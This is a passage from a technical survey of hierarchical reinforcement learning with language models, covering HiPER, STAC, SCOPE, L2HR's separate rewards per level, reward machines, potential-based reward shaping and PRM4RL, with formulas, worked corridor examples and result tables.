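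With two monsters and simple language, HRLLI won 60% of games. Reader, the best earlier method, plans with a learned model of the game and won 50%. With natural language and the sentences in random order, HRLLI won 29% and Reader won 24%. A planner with access to the real simulator won 83%, so HRLLI still has much room to improve. With one monster, HRLLI's lead was 16 points in the hardest setting and zero in the easiest, and results varied widely between runs.

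Zhang and colleagues also varied how long the agent kept each sentence. Intervals of 5 to 20 steps gave similar results, and an interval of 40 steps did slightly worse. Selecting a new sentence at every step did noticeably worse, although it lets the agent react fastest.

### One language model as both levels

*HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to write its own subgoals and act on them. At every turn, the model writes whether to keep or switch its subgoal, then the subgoal in words, then an action. If it keeps the subgoal, it copies the old one. Nobody labels good subgoals, and the main reward is 10 for completing the task. The test tasks were household chores in the text game ALFWorld and shopping on the simulated website WebShop.

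Training makes a choice more likely if its advantage is positive, that is, if it led to a higher return than expected. HiPER estimates separate advantages for the three decisions. It uses two value functions: $V^H(s)$ is the return to expect when the model is about to write a new subgoal, and $V^L(s, g)$ is the return to expect while it pursues subgoal $g$. The basic error terms for a subgoal that lasts $k$ turns and for a single action are

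$$\delta^H = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \gamma^j r_{t+j} + \gamma^k V^H(s_{t+k}) - V^H(s_t)$$

$$\delta^L = r_t + \gamma V^L(s_{t+1}, g) - V^L(s_t, g)$$

On the last turn of a subgoal, $V^H(s_{t+1})$ replaces $V^L(s_{t+1}, g)$ in the second formula, so the final action gets credit for leaving the agent in a good position for its next subgoal. HiPER adds up the error terms over later subgoals or actions, with decreasing weights, to get the advantages. The decision to keep or switch has the advantage

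$$A^{\text{switch}} = (q - \beta)\left[V^H(s) - V^L(s, g)\right]$$

where $q$ is 1 for switching and 0 for keeping, and $\beta$ is the probability of switching. If a new subgoal promises a return of 6, the old one promises 5 and $\beta$ is 0.5, then switching gets +0.5 and keeping gets −0.5. HiPER trains only on attempts by the current model, which avoids the outdated transitions of a replay buffer.

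The table gives success rates on ALFWorld with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. PPO is a standard method with one value function. GRPO compares whole attempts at the same task, and GiGPO also compares individual steps.

| Training method | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that asks for subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68.2% | 81.3% |
| GRPO | 71.1% | 69.8% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 91.1% |
| HiPER | – | 95.3% |

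With a 7-billion-parameter model, HiPER reached 97.4% on ALFWorld, compared with 90.8% for GiGPO, and 83.3% on WebShop, compared with 75.2% for GiGPO. On chores that involve fetching two objects, HiPER led by 16 points.

Writing subgoals accounts for 13 points of HiPER's 27-point lead over ordinary PPO, since PPO gains that much from the prompt alone. HiPER also subtracts a penalty on every turn that keeps the old subgoal, to stop the model from holding one subgoal for the whole attempt. Without this penalty, HiPER succeeded 76.6% of the time, less often than PPO with the same prompt. In these results, the separate advantages therefore beat PPO only when combined with the penalty. The best penalty was 0.3 per turn, so keeping a subgoal for 49 turns subtracts 14.7, more than the reward for success.

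### Subgoals that last one turn

Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*, trained an even smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, to study how long HiPER's subgoals last. On 55% of turns in ALFWorld and 60% in WebShop, the model replaced a subgoal it had written only one turn earlier. A subgoal that lasts one turn does little more than describe the next action, so the agent in effect has a single level again. The opposite problem, keeping a subgoal that was already at least eight turns old, was rarer, occurring on 15% of turns in ALFWorld and 11% in WebShop.

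HiPER's formula for the switching advantage allows both problems. It compares two estimates of future return and does not account for how long the current subgoal has lasted. If the estimate for a new subgoal is slightly too high, the model can learn to switch subgoals every time.

The new method, STAC, subtracts a fixed cost from this advantage after rescaling it to $\bar{A}$. With $d$ as the number of turns the current subgoal has been active, the result is

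$$\bar{A} - 0.1 \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{switch and } d = 1] - 0.1 \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{keep and } d \geq 8]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The limit of eight comes from dividing the 50 turns of an attempt by the average number of subgoals in solved tasks, about 5.6 in ALFWorld, and rounding down. HiPER's penalty for keeping a subgoal changes the reward and so affects all the value estimates. STAC's costs affect only the decision to keep or switch.

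| Success rate at the best checkpoint | GiGPO | HiPER | STAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-0.6B | 59.1% | 83.3% | 91.4% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-0.6B | 51.3% | 61.4% | 69.3% |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.2-1B | 12.5% | 28.6% | 52.1% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-1B | 1.6% | 1.8% | 17.6% |

In ALFWorld, the average length of the Qwen3 model's subgoals rose from 1.7 to 4.0 turns, and early switches fell to 7% of turns. Most of the gain seems to come from the penalty on early switching, which alone raised success to 89.2%, compared with 84.1% for the penalty on old subgoals alone. With three runs per method, the differences in success between these versions are within the noise.

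The comparison with HiPER has a larger weakness. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues set HiPER's penalty for keeping subgoals to zero, although Peng and colleagues had found that this penalty added almost 19 points with Qwen2.5-1.5B. With that larger model, STAC finished training 4.7 points ahead of HiPER, which scored 85.2%. A well-chosen penalty might have narrowed the gap.

At the end of one HiPER run, only 1.6% of the agent's outputs were in the required format, so most of its decisions to keep or switch subgoals were unreadable. The agent still solved 81% of the validation tasks. A high success rate is therefore weak evidence that an agent is using its subgoals.

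### A sensible subgoal that the low level cannot reach

HiPER's low-level policy starts as a trained language model, whereas a robot's often starts with random movements. Suppose a language model proposes cell 4 as the first subgoal in the corridor. This is a good subgoal, but an untrained low-level policy reaches it in only one of 81 tries. A reward given only for reaching cell 4 would therefore give the policy almost nothing to learn from, while a reward based on distance would give it more.

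A feasibility check like SayCan's, which multiplies a subgoal's usefulness by the low level's chance of reaching it, would at first steer the high level away from cell 4. Suppose the language model rates the usefulness of cell 1 at 0.1 and cell 4 at 0.9. The untrained low level reaches cell 1 within four steps 80% of the time but rarely reaches cell 4, so the products are 0.08 for cell 1 and 0.01 for cell 4, and the agent goes to cell 1. But three such one-cell subgoals cover only three cells, and the final goal is twelve cells away. If the low level practises only these short moves, its estimated chance of reaching cell 4 may stay low for a long time. Once it steps correctly three times in four, the products are 0.10 for cell 1 and 0.28 for cell 4, so the agent goes to cell 4. The check therefore needs up-to-date estimates, and the low level needs some practice at subgoals it usually fails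 to reach.

*SCOPE* (Lu, Seshadri and Suleman, 2025) tested a similar case in TextCraft, a text game about crafting items. A language model was used only at the start, to read 50 demonstrations and write two Python functions, one that splits a demonstration into subgoals and one that checks whether the agent has reached a subgoal. A small low-level network was trained first, and then a high-level network was trained in a learned simulation of the game. If the low-level network could not reach a proposed subgoal in the simulation, the state did not change, and the high-level network learned to propose easier ones.

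This agent succeeded in 56% of games. Lu and colleagues also gave the low level fixed lists of subgoals taken from successful demonstrations, so every subgoal was reachable in principle. Success fell to 24%, below the 28% for an agent with no subgoals. Success was 58% when the agent had subgoals of the same kind and a high level that could adapt them. The chance of failure also grows with the length of a fixed list. A low level that reaches each subgoal 90% of the time completes five in a row only 59% of the time.

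Subgoals that named the wrong items did even more harm. When the researchers swapped a quarter of the item names in the language model's subgoals, the success rate dropped to 9%.

In SCOPE, the low level finishes training before the high level begins to adapt. If both learn together, the high level may keep avoiding cell 4 because of old failures there, even after the low level has improved. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends measuring the low level's success separately before attributing failures to the high level. Training can also reuse a failed attempt by replacing its subgoal with one that the agent did reach.

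## A separate reward for each level

People often want an agent to do more than reach every subgoal. For example, someone who sends a robot to carry apples and eggs to the sink may also want it to alternate between the two and to keep away from a stool while handling eggs. Qian and colleagues propose one reward for choosing the next subtask, which covers alternating, and another for how the robot carries out a subtask, which covers avoiding the stool.

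Their agents use the options framework with a fixed list of named subtasks, such as "pick up an egg". If $o$ is the current option and $o^-$ the previous one, the two rewards are

$$r_L(s, o, a) \qquad \text{and} \qquad r_H(o^-, s, o)$$

The low-level reward $r_L$ scores action $a$ in state $s$ while the agent carries out option $o$. It can penalise going near the stool during "pick up an egg" but not during "pick up an apple". The high-level reward $r_H$ scores the choice of option $o$ in state $s$ right after option $o^-$, so it can include a bonus for choosing "pick up an egg" after "put down an apple". A flat reward $r(s, a)$ doesn't depend on $o$ or $o^-$.

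Most tasks already have a reward for completion, and the instruction adds a term to it at each level:

$$r_L = r_p + \tilde{r}_L \qquad \text{and} \qquad r_H = r_{\text{opt}} + \tilde{r}_H$$

Here $r_p$ is the pseudo-reward for completing the subtask, and $r_{\text{opt}}$ is the discounted sum of the task's own rewards while the option runs. The terms with a tilde come from the instruction.

The hierarchical reward design problem is to find the pair of rewards whose trained policies get the best score:

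$$(r_H^{*}, r_L^{*}) = \arg\max_{(r_H,\, r_L)} F\big(\mathcal{A}(r_H, r_L)\big)$$

Generating a separate reward for each level is Eureka's search problem with two rewards instead of one. When the instruction is in ordinary language, Qian and colleagues allow the score $F$ to be used only in the final evaluation, which rules out a search like Eureka's.

### An instruction that a flat reward cannot express

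A robot might be told to "deliver a different item from the last one", with two apples and two eggs on the table. Once it has delivered one of each, the state is the same whichever it delivered last, provided everything lies in the same place. But the robot should fetch an apple next if it delivered the egg last, and an egg otherwise. A flat reward has the same value for picking up the apple in both cases.

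Qian and colleagues base their proof on a shared state of this kind. Some arithmetic shows what a flat reward can and cannot do here. Let $x$ be the total reward for delivering an apple and then an egg from the start, and $y$ the total for an egg and then an apple. From the shared state onward, let $u$ be the total for an apple and then an egg, and $v$ the total for an egg and then an apple. Without discounting, the four orders earn:

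| Order of deliveries | Follows the instruction? | Total flat reward |
|---|---|---|
| apple, egg, apple, egg | yes | $x + u$ |
| egg, apple, egg, apple | yes | $y + v$ |
| apple, egg, egg, apple | no | $x + v$ |
| egg, apple, apple, egg | no | $y + u$ |

The totals for the two correct orders add up to $x + y + u + v$, and so do the totals for the two incorrect ones. So no flat reward can rank both correct orders above both incorrect ones. A high-level reward can, because it allows $u$ and $v$ to depend on the last delivery.

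Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved a more general result in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They considered tasks defined by a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of whole attempts. They showed that each type includes tasks that no reward function based only on the current state and action can capture.

However, a robot can follow the instruction by using just one of the correct orders. With $x = u = 1$ and $y = v = 0$, the order apple, egg, apple, egg earns 2, and no other order earns more than 1. With this flat reward, the robot would learn to alternate, as long as it always starts with all four items on the table and makes no mistakes. But the other correct order earns 0, the lowest total. If the robot delivered an egg first by accident and then an apple, the reward would favour a second apple. A similar flat reward works for the instruction to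 deliver all supplies of one type before switching to another, since it can favour food for as long as any is left.

The argument for a separate low-level reward is simpler. A robot passing the stool with empty hands may be heading for an egg or an apple. A flat reward doesn't distinguish between these goals, so it penalises the robot in both cases or in neither.

### Adding the history to the state

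The proof assumes a state that leaves out the last delivery, which a designer could add. The most general solution is to add the whole history, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) puts the complexity for a history of length $H$ at up to $O((|\mathcal{S}| + |\mathcal{A}|)^H)$. In the corridor, with three possible moves at each of 12 steps, an agent could face 265,720 different histories when choosing a move, compared with at most 156 combinations of cell and step. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on the full history are a reasonable target for learning.

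Many instructions need only a short summary of the history. For alternating deliveries, one variable added to the state, with the values "none", "apple" and "egg", is enough. This idea is older than language models. *Rewarding Behaviors* presents an algorithm that builds the larger state automatically from rewards written as logical formulas about the past. If nobody knows in advance what the reward depends on, an agent can try to learn the summary from experience, as in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019).

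*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) keeps the summary in a small state machine, whose state $u$ changes when certain events happen. In its example of delivering coffee to an office, the machine changes state when the agent picks up the coffee, and reaching the office earns a reward only in the new state. The agent's earlier history can affect the reward for a given $s$, but not for a given pair $(s, u)$, so standard learning methods work on the pairs.

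Qian and colleagues' high-level reward works the same way. Their high-level policy takes the pair $(o^-, s)$ as input, so $r_H$ is a flat reward on a larger state. Their claim that hierarchical rewards are strictly more expressive than flat ones is therefore true only if the flat reward must be defined on the original state.

In practice, $r_H$ is easier to use than a reward machine because a two-level agent already records its previous option, $o^-$, whereas a reward machine needs someone to choose which events matter and provide a labelling function, a program that detects them. But $o^-$ goes back only one option. If an attempt to pick up an egg fails, "pick up an egg" becomes the previous option, and the record of the last delivery is lost. With an endless supply of items, $r_H$ also cannot express "make every third delivery an egg" unless the state keeps track of earlier deliveries.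 A reward machine can do this with three states, but it cannot keep an unlimited count, such as how many times the agent has visited a place.

Qian and colleagues noted that it was unclear how easily people's instructions could be turned into reward machines. Language models make this easier. *ARM-FM* (2025) generates the machines from task descriptions. It also gives the policy a vector for the text describing the machine's current state, so the agent can reuse skills. For *RM-VLM* (2026), Parac, Ardon and colleagues had the model Gemma-4-31B write ten machines for each of 12 tasks. Of the 120 machines, 114 were equivalent to an expert's and the other six were malformed.

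One of these tasks was to pick up a ball, then a box, then another ball. Agents with a reward machine succeeded in 93% of attempts, compared with at most 44% for three methods without one. These agents trained on expert-written machines, so the result doesn't show how well the machines that Gemma wrote would work. Gemma did label the events from images, and its mistakes could greatly lower the success rate. When the task was to close and lock a drawer and a window, agents succeeded in 53% of attempts with Gemma's labels and 97% with correct ones. Neither Parac and colleagues nor Qian and colleagues compared reward machines with separate rewards for the two levels.

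### How L2HR writes and filters the rewards

Qian and colleagues' method, Language to Hierarchical Rewards (L2HR), uses a prompt adapted from Eureka's. For each level, the prompt contains:

- a description of the task and the size of its reward, but not the reward's code;
- the parts of the environment's code that define the states and actions;
- descriptions of the options and, for the low level, the actions;
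- the instruction for that level;
- coding rules and advice on how large the new reward should be.

A person splits the instruction into its high-level and low-level parts beforehand. The rules also forbid code that stores information from one call to the next. Training then has two stages:

1. GPT-4o writes eight low-level rewards. L2HR discards any that do not compile or that use variables missing from the prompt.
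2. A low-level policy trains on each remaining reward plus the pseudo-reward $r_p$. L2HR keeps the policies whose total pseudo-reward passes a threshold for completing subtasks.
3. GPT-4o writes eight high-level rewards, which go through the same code checks.
4. For each remaining high-level reward, a high-level policy trains on top of one of the low-level policies from stage one. L2HR returns every pair of policies whose total task reward passes a second threshold.

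The low level has stopped changing by the time the high level starts to train, so the high level's stored transitions stay valid. Each transition also has to include the previous option, since the reward depends on it. The drawback is that each trial needs up to 16 training runs.

Both thresholds measure only task completion, so an agent that finishes the task but ignores the instruction still passes them. L2HR also never revises a reward in response to the agent's behavior.

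### Results in three simulated tasks

Qian and colleagues ran three trials for each task, giving 24 candidate rewards per method. Their baseline also trained two-level agents, but GPT-4o wrote a single flat reward for the whole instruction, and both levels trained partly on that reward.

In Rescue World, a robot on a grid delivers food and medical supplies. In iTHOR, a simulated household, a robot carries two apples and two eggs to the sink. Each task has eight subtasks, which take up to about 10 steps each in Rescue World and 30 in iTHOR. In Kitchen, based on the video game Overcooked, the agent makes a salad in five subtasks. Kitchen comes with ready-made low-level controllers, so it needs only a high-level reward.

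Hand-written scores measured how well the agents followed the instructions. The table gives the share of agents with the maximum score on every instruction, counting only candidates whose agents completed the task.

| Task | Instructions | Flat reward | Separate rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue World | Deliver all supplies of one type before switching; avoid danger zones while carrying supplies | 12.50% | 69.23% |
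| iTHOR | Deliver a different item from the last one; avoid the stool when handling eggs | 0% | 62.50% |
| Kitchen | Chop tomato, then onion, then lettuce | 10.00% | 92.86% |

Agents trained without any reward for following the instructions never achieved this in any of the tasks.

In Rescue World and iTHOR, the baseline prompt required a reward that was nearly impossible to write, because it depended on the last delivery, which the state did not include and the code was not allowed to store. Qian and colleagues report that GPT-4o invented variables such as `last_delivered_type` or guessed the last item from the robot's location. In one Rescue World example, its code set the last delivery to −1, with the comment "to be inferred from context", so the bonus for choosing the right item never applied. The large gaps in these two tasks therefore partly reflect the missing variable. A flat reward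 with the last delivery added to the state would have been a fairer baseline, but Qian and colleagues did not test one.

One of the flat rewards for iTHOR has the same mistake as the corridor reward. While there are apples on the table and none in the sink, it gives 5 points for every attempt to pick something up, even if the robot is nowhere near an item. The robot can repeat this action at every step, whereas delivering an item gives only 10 points.

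The flat rewards that Qian and colleagues wrote by hand also failed to produce alternating deliveries. In iTHOR, they averaged 7.80 out of 15 points for alternating, compared with 15 for hand-written hierarchical rewards. But a flat reward that favours the order apple, egg, apple, egg could in principle earn all 15. For the stool, the hand-written flat reward got a perfect score by always keeping the robot away from it, which is more than the instruction required.

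Kitchen is a better test of whether separate rewards are easier to write. The state shows which ingredients are already chopped, so a flat reward can express the order. Hand-written rewards of both kinds worked every time, but only one of GPT-4o's flat rewards did. A high-level reward can refer directly to the option "chop onion", while the code for a flat reward has to determine from coordinates and movements what the agent is chopping. In one example, GPT-4o mixed up the two axes, so the code treated a move up as a move to the left. A newer model might make fewer such mistakes, which would narrow the gap in Kitchen, but it would not supply the missing variable in the other two tasks.

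The percentages also exclude every candidate whose agent failed the task. With at most 24 candidates, 69.23% must be 9 out of 13, and 92.86% must be 13 out of 14. Out of all 24 candidates, separate rewards produced fully correct behaviour for 38% in Rescue World and 54% in Kitchen, where the flat reward did so for only one candidate (4%). Excluding the failures is reasonable for someone using L2HR, since its thresholds discard them too. But in Rescue World that person would be left with 13 agents and would have to find out which four do not fully follow the instructions.

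People who watched videos of the agents also preferred those trained with separate rewards. Qian and colleagues recruited 40 participants and used the answers of the 30 who passed attention checks, 15 for Rescue World and 15 for Kitchen. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how well each agent followed the written instructions, without knowing which method had produced it.

| Instruction | Flat reward | Separate rewards |
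|---|---|---|
| Rescue World, order of deliveries | 2.42 | 4.76 |
| Rescue World, overall | 3.46 | 4.64 |
| Kitchen, order of chopping | 1.70 | 4.47 |

Ratings for avoiding danger zones were similar, because the state shows whether the robot is carrying something and a flat reward can use that information. The ratings support the hand-written scores but, like those scores, cover only agents that had completed the task.

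All the experiments used simulation and a short list of options that people had chosen in advance. Qian and colleagues leave discovering options to future work. A high level that can choose any position as a subgoal has no such list of options, so its reward function would have to compare the new subgoal with the previous one by something other than name.

L2HR adds rewards to change which policy is best, so their size matters. In iTHOR, the prompt specifies a penalty of 0.1 per step, so the robot loses 3 points on a 30-step trip. A bonus for alternating has to outweigh the penalty for a longer trip without becoming more attractive than the deliveries. Even with hand-written rewards, Qian and colleagues found that whether the robot alternated depended heavily on the size of the bonus. They therefore told GPT-4o how long the trips could take and asked for a bonus well above the step penalties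 but below the reward for a delivery. In one example, GPT-4o's bonus was 8.

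## Reward shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Qian and colleagues added rewards to change which policy is best. With a sparse reward, the aim is usually to help the agent learn the same behaviour faster. Reward shaping does this by adding reward for intermediate progress towards the same goal, but poorly chosen rewards can change the best policy. Suppose the agent in the corridor also earns 0.1 for every step towards cell 12, and nothing for staying or stepping back. Under the limit of 12 steps, walking to the goal is still best, since it earns 2.2 and pacing between cells 0 and 1 earns 0.6. But if an attempt ends only when the agent reaches cell 12, pacing has earned 2.3 after 45 steps and continues to earn reward indefinitely. Discounting prevents this problem only if it is steep enough. At $\gamma = 0.9$, walking to the goal is worth 1.03 and endless pacing 0.53, while at $\gamma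 = 0.99$ walking is worth 2.03 and pacing 5.03.

Randløv and Alstrøm encountered this problem in 1998 with a simulated bicycle. Their agent earned extra reward whenever it rode closer to the goal and lost nothing when it rode further off. According to Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), the agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

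### Paying for the change in a score

The agent stops pacing if a step back costs as much as a step forward earns. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, put this idea in a general form. A potential function $\Phi$ gives every state a score, and the shaping reward is the discounted change in that score:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the learner's discount factor. Ng and colleagues proved that a policy is optimal with $F$ added to the task's reward if and only if it is optimal without it. The potential can be any bounded function of the state, even a poor one. They also proved that no other form of shaping reward preserves the optimal policies in every environment. Other forms can still preserve them in a particular environment, as the 0.1 per step does in the 12-step corridor.

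The proof takes a few lines. Follow an agent through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$ and add up its discounted shaping rewards:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they all cancel. As $T$ grows, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero if $\gamma$ is below 1 and $\Phi$ is bounded. The remaining term, $-\Phi(s_0)$, depends on where the agent starts and on nothing it does afterwards. Shaping therefore moves the return of every policy by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. Applied from any state $s$, the same argument gives

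$$Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) - \Phi(s)$$

where $Q'$ is the Q-function with shaping. All actions in a state lose the same amount, so the best one is still the best. Because this holds for every policy, Klassen points out, a nearly optimal policy under the shaped reward is also nearly optimal for the original task.

In the corridor, with $\Phi = \text{cell}/12$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the step from cell 0 to cell 1 earns $0.9 \times \frac{1}{12} = 0.075$. The step back earns $-\frac{1}{12}$, which is $-0.075$ after one step of discounting, so the loop earns nothing in total. Without the $\gamma$ in $F$, every loop would still earn a net 0.008.

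A similar change fixes the faulty milestone reward in the earlier corridor code. Let the potential be 0.5 in cells 4 to 7 and 1 in cells 8 to 11. With $\gamma = 1$, entering cell 4 from cell 3 gives a shaping reward of 0.5, staying there gives 0, and stepping back gives $-0.5$. If the score has to reflect which subgoals the agent has already reached, the potential can depend on the history of states. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the same cancellation to prove that this also leaves the best policy unchanged.

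### The same sum over k steps

In a two-level agent, the shaping rewards collected while one subgoal is in force also cancel, apart from the first and last potentials:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \gamma^i\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+i+1}) - \Phi(s_{t+i})\big] = \gamma^k\,\Phi(s_{t+k}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

This is the shaping reward for the high level. A high level that chooses every $k$ steps discounts by $\gamma^k$ between choices, so the expression is again a discounted change in potential, and the theorem applies. If the high level has its own discount factor per choice, that factor replaces $\gamma^k$. The formula uses only $s_t$ and $s_{t+k}$, which are already in the stored high-level transition.

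For the failed attempt in the corridor, with $\Phi = \text{cell}/12$ and $\gamma = 1$, the formula gives:

| Steps | Subgoal | Cells | Task reward | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 4 | 0 to 3 | 0 | 3/12 = 0.25 |
| 5–8 | 8 | 3 to 5 | 0 | 2/12 = 0.17 |
| 9–12 | 12 | 5 to 7 | 0 | 2/12 = 0.17 |

The high level now learns something from an attempt that previously gave it three zeros. However, the shaping reward depends on where the low level went, not on where the high level sent it. With the same subgoal of 4, a perfect low level would reach cell 4 and earn the high level 0.33 instead of 0.25. Stored transitions therefore still go stale as the low level improves. (Shaping leaves the goal of a stored transition alone, whereas goal relabelling changes the goal and recomputes the reward to match.)

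The low level can also receive shaping, but each subgoal is then a separate short task. If the agent starts in cell 0 with subgoal 2, a potential of cell/12 gives it a total shaping reward of 2/12 for stopping in cell 2 and 4/12 for continuing to cell 4. To keep the low level from overshooting, the designer has to subtract the final cell's potential when the $k$ steps end.

### Conditions that are easy to break

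The same correction applies at the end of a whole attempt. The proof assumes that the task never ends, so it drops the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$. But most attempts do end, and the agent then keeps the potential of its final state. The standard remedy, which comes from a 2017 analysis by Grześ, is to set the potential to zero in every terminal state and at a fixed time limit. Bahrpeyma (2026) describes it in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*.

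In the failed attempt, the last shaping reward then becomes $0 - \frac{5}{12} = -0.42$ instead of 0.17, and the three rewards add up to 0. A successful attempt through cells 4 and 8 earns 0.33, 0.33 and $1 - 0.67 = 0.33$, a total of 1. These totals are the same as without shaping, but the successful agent gets its reward in three parts.

Leftover potential can change the best policy. Suppose the last move into cell 12 is a jump that succeeds 40% of the time and otherwise sends the agent back to cell 0 just as time runs out. In the original task, jumping is worth 0.4 and staying in cell 11 is worth 0. If the agent keeps its final potential, jumping is worth $0.4 \times (1 + 1) = 0.8$ but staying is worth $\frac{11}{12} \approx 0.92$, so the agent would learn never to jump.

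Some episodes stop only because the programmer set a time limit for convenience. If the learner still adds an estimate of the rewards that would have followed, the last state is not terminal and should keep its potential.

Potentials that change during training need care too. A language model might rewrite its progress function halfway through, for example. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the best policy survives such changes if each transition uses the potential in force when the agent left the old state and the one in force when it arrived in the new state:

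$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) - \Phi_t(s_t)$$

The terms still cancel, because each state's potential is the same when the agent arrives and when it leaves. A replay buffer can prevent this cancellation. Suppose the potential changes from cell/12 to cell/6, and the buffer holds a transition in which the agent stood still in cell 3. If the learner recomputes only the next state's potential, standing still appears to earn $0.5 - 0.25 = 0.25$ every time the learner trains on that transition, and no later transition offsets this reward. Recomputing both terms with the new potential gives the correct value of 0. Bahrpeyma notes that even then, the learner works on a series of different problems, and the theorem does not cover how well a neural network learns under those changes.

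Asking the language model to write a potential directly avoids having to convert its reward code into one. Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a general method for this conversion in 2015, but according to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), later work by Behboudian and colleagues showed that the method can alter the best policy.

### Shaping as a head start

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed what a potential does to the learning itself. Take two Q-learning agents. One receives the shaping reward and starts with Q-values $Q_0(s, a)$. The other gets no shaping but starts with $Q_0(s, a) + \Phi(s)$. If both learn from the same transition, the first agent's error term is

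$$r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

and the second agent's is

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'}\big[Q(s', a') + \Phi(s')\big] - \big[Q(s, a) + \Phi(s)\big]$$

These are equal, so both agents make the same update, and the second agent's Q-values stay higher by $\Phi(s)$ throughout training. They also behave the same way if they choose actions by the differences between Q-values, as almost all agents do. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) derive the rule about terminal states from this equivalence. Nothing follows a terminal state, so its starting value must be zero.

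Shaping gives the learner a first guess at the values, and a bad guess takes time to correct. Suppose the corridor has no step limit, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the learning rate is 1. An agent that starts from $\Phi = \text{cell}/12$ and tries each move once in cell 0 finds that going right is worth 0.075 and the other moves less, so it goes right. With the upside-down potential $1 - \text{cell}/12$, going right appears to be worth 0.825 and staying put 0.9. The best policy is still to walk to cell 12, but the agent has to lower the inflated values near the start before it gets there. Wiewiora points out that Q-values that start too low can also slow learning. In the worst case, the time needed to find the goal even once grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

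The ideal potential is the optimal value of each state, meaning the return that the best policy gets from there. With that potential, Klassen explains, every state has an optimal value of zero after shaping. The best action then has a Q-value of zero and any worse action a negative one, so the agent never needs to look more than one step ahead. Nobody has these values before training, but a rough estimate may do. One of the tasks that Ng and colleagues used was a grid in which the agent picks up four flags in order and then goes to the goal, at a cost of 1 per step. Their potential was

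$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\,t$$

where $n$ is the number of subgoals achieved so far and $t$ is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly. It assumes that the five stages take equally long and that the agent is halfway through the current one.

Wiewiora's proof covers Q-learning with a table of values and some related methods, but neural networks can behave differently. Müller and Kudenko found that adding a constant to the potential measurably changed how well shaping worked in deep reinforcement learning, even though it changes every return by the same amount and so should not affect the best policy.

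### PRM4RL: model-written progress as the potential

Someone still has to write the potential for each new task, and a language model can do this from a description. In PRM4RL, by Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, GPT-4o reads a description of the task and the simulator and answers with three pieces of Python:

- a list of subtasks in the form "verb + noun", such as "grasp object";
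- a detector that works out from the state which subtask the robot is on;
- a progress function that adds the number of finished subtasks to the progress on the current one, which should run from 0 to 1.

A robot halfway through its third subtask thus has a progress of 2.5. This number is the potential, and the full reward is

$$R_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) + r_{\text{bonus}} \cdot \mathbf{1}[s_{t+1} \text{ is a success}]$$

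GPT-4o runs once, before training. A single policy controls the robot and takes a vector representing the current subtask's name as an extra input. There is no high-level policy because the detector selects the next subtask.

Zhang and colleagues tested PRM4RL on ten tasks from MetaWorld and five from ManiSkill, two sets of simulated robot-arm tasks, with five training runs each. On nearly all of the tasks, PRM4RL learned faster and succeeded more often than an expert-written reward, Text2Reward and a version of ELLM that paid only for finished subtasks. On two of the hardest, picking an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, it succeeded almost every time, while the other methods' success rates stayed below 15%. The comparison with Text2Reward was somewhat uneven because, for seven of the tasks, they reused reward functions that the older GPT-4 had written for the original Text2Reward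 experiments.

They then removed parts of the method on the MetaWorld tasks. Without the subtask names, the policy learned more slowly but still did better than with Text2Reward. With the subtask names but the expert's reward in place of the progress reward, the policy performed much as it did with the expert's reward alone, so most of the benefit came from the progress reward.

The most informative version kept the progress function but rewarded the agent at every step for its current progress instead of the change in progress. Success rose at first and then fell, while the reward per attempt kept rising. Someone watching only the reward curve would have thought training was going well.

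### Whether PRM4RL meets the conditions

PRM4RL's reward has the right form to leave the best policy unchanged. It includes the discount factor, and the progress function does not change during training, so rewards stored in a replay buffer stay consistent with new ones. How the reward handles the end of an attempt is less clear, because Zhang and colleagues do not specify the potential at that point or the size of the success bonus, and their proof does not cover attempts that end.

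They do print the code that GPT-4o wrote for picking up an object and moving it to a goal. It divides the task into moving to the object, grasping it, moving to the goal and releasing it, and it contains three mistakes:

1. While the gripper approaches the object, the code compares the gripper's distance to the object with its distance to the place where the object started. Until the object moves, these are equal, so approaching it earns no progress.
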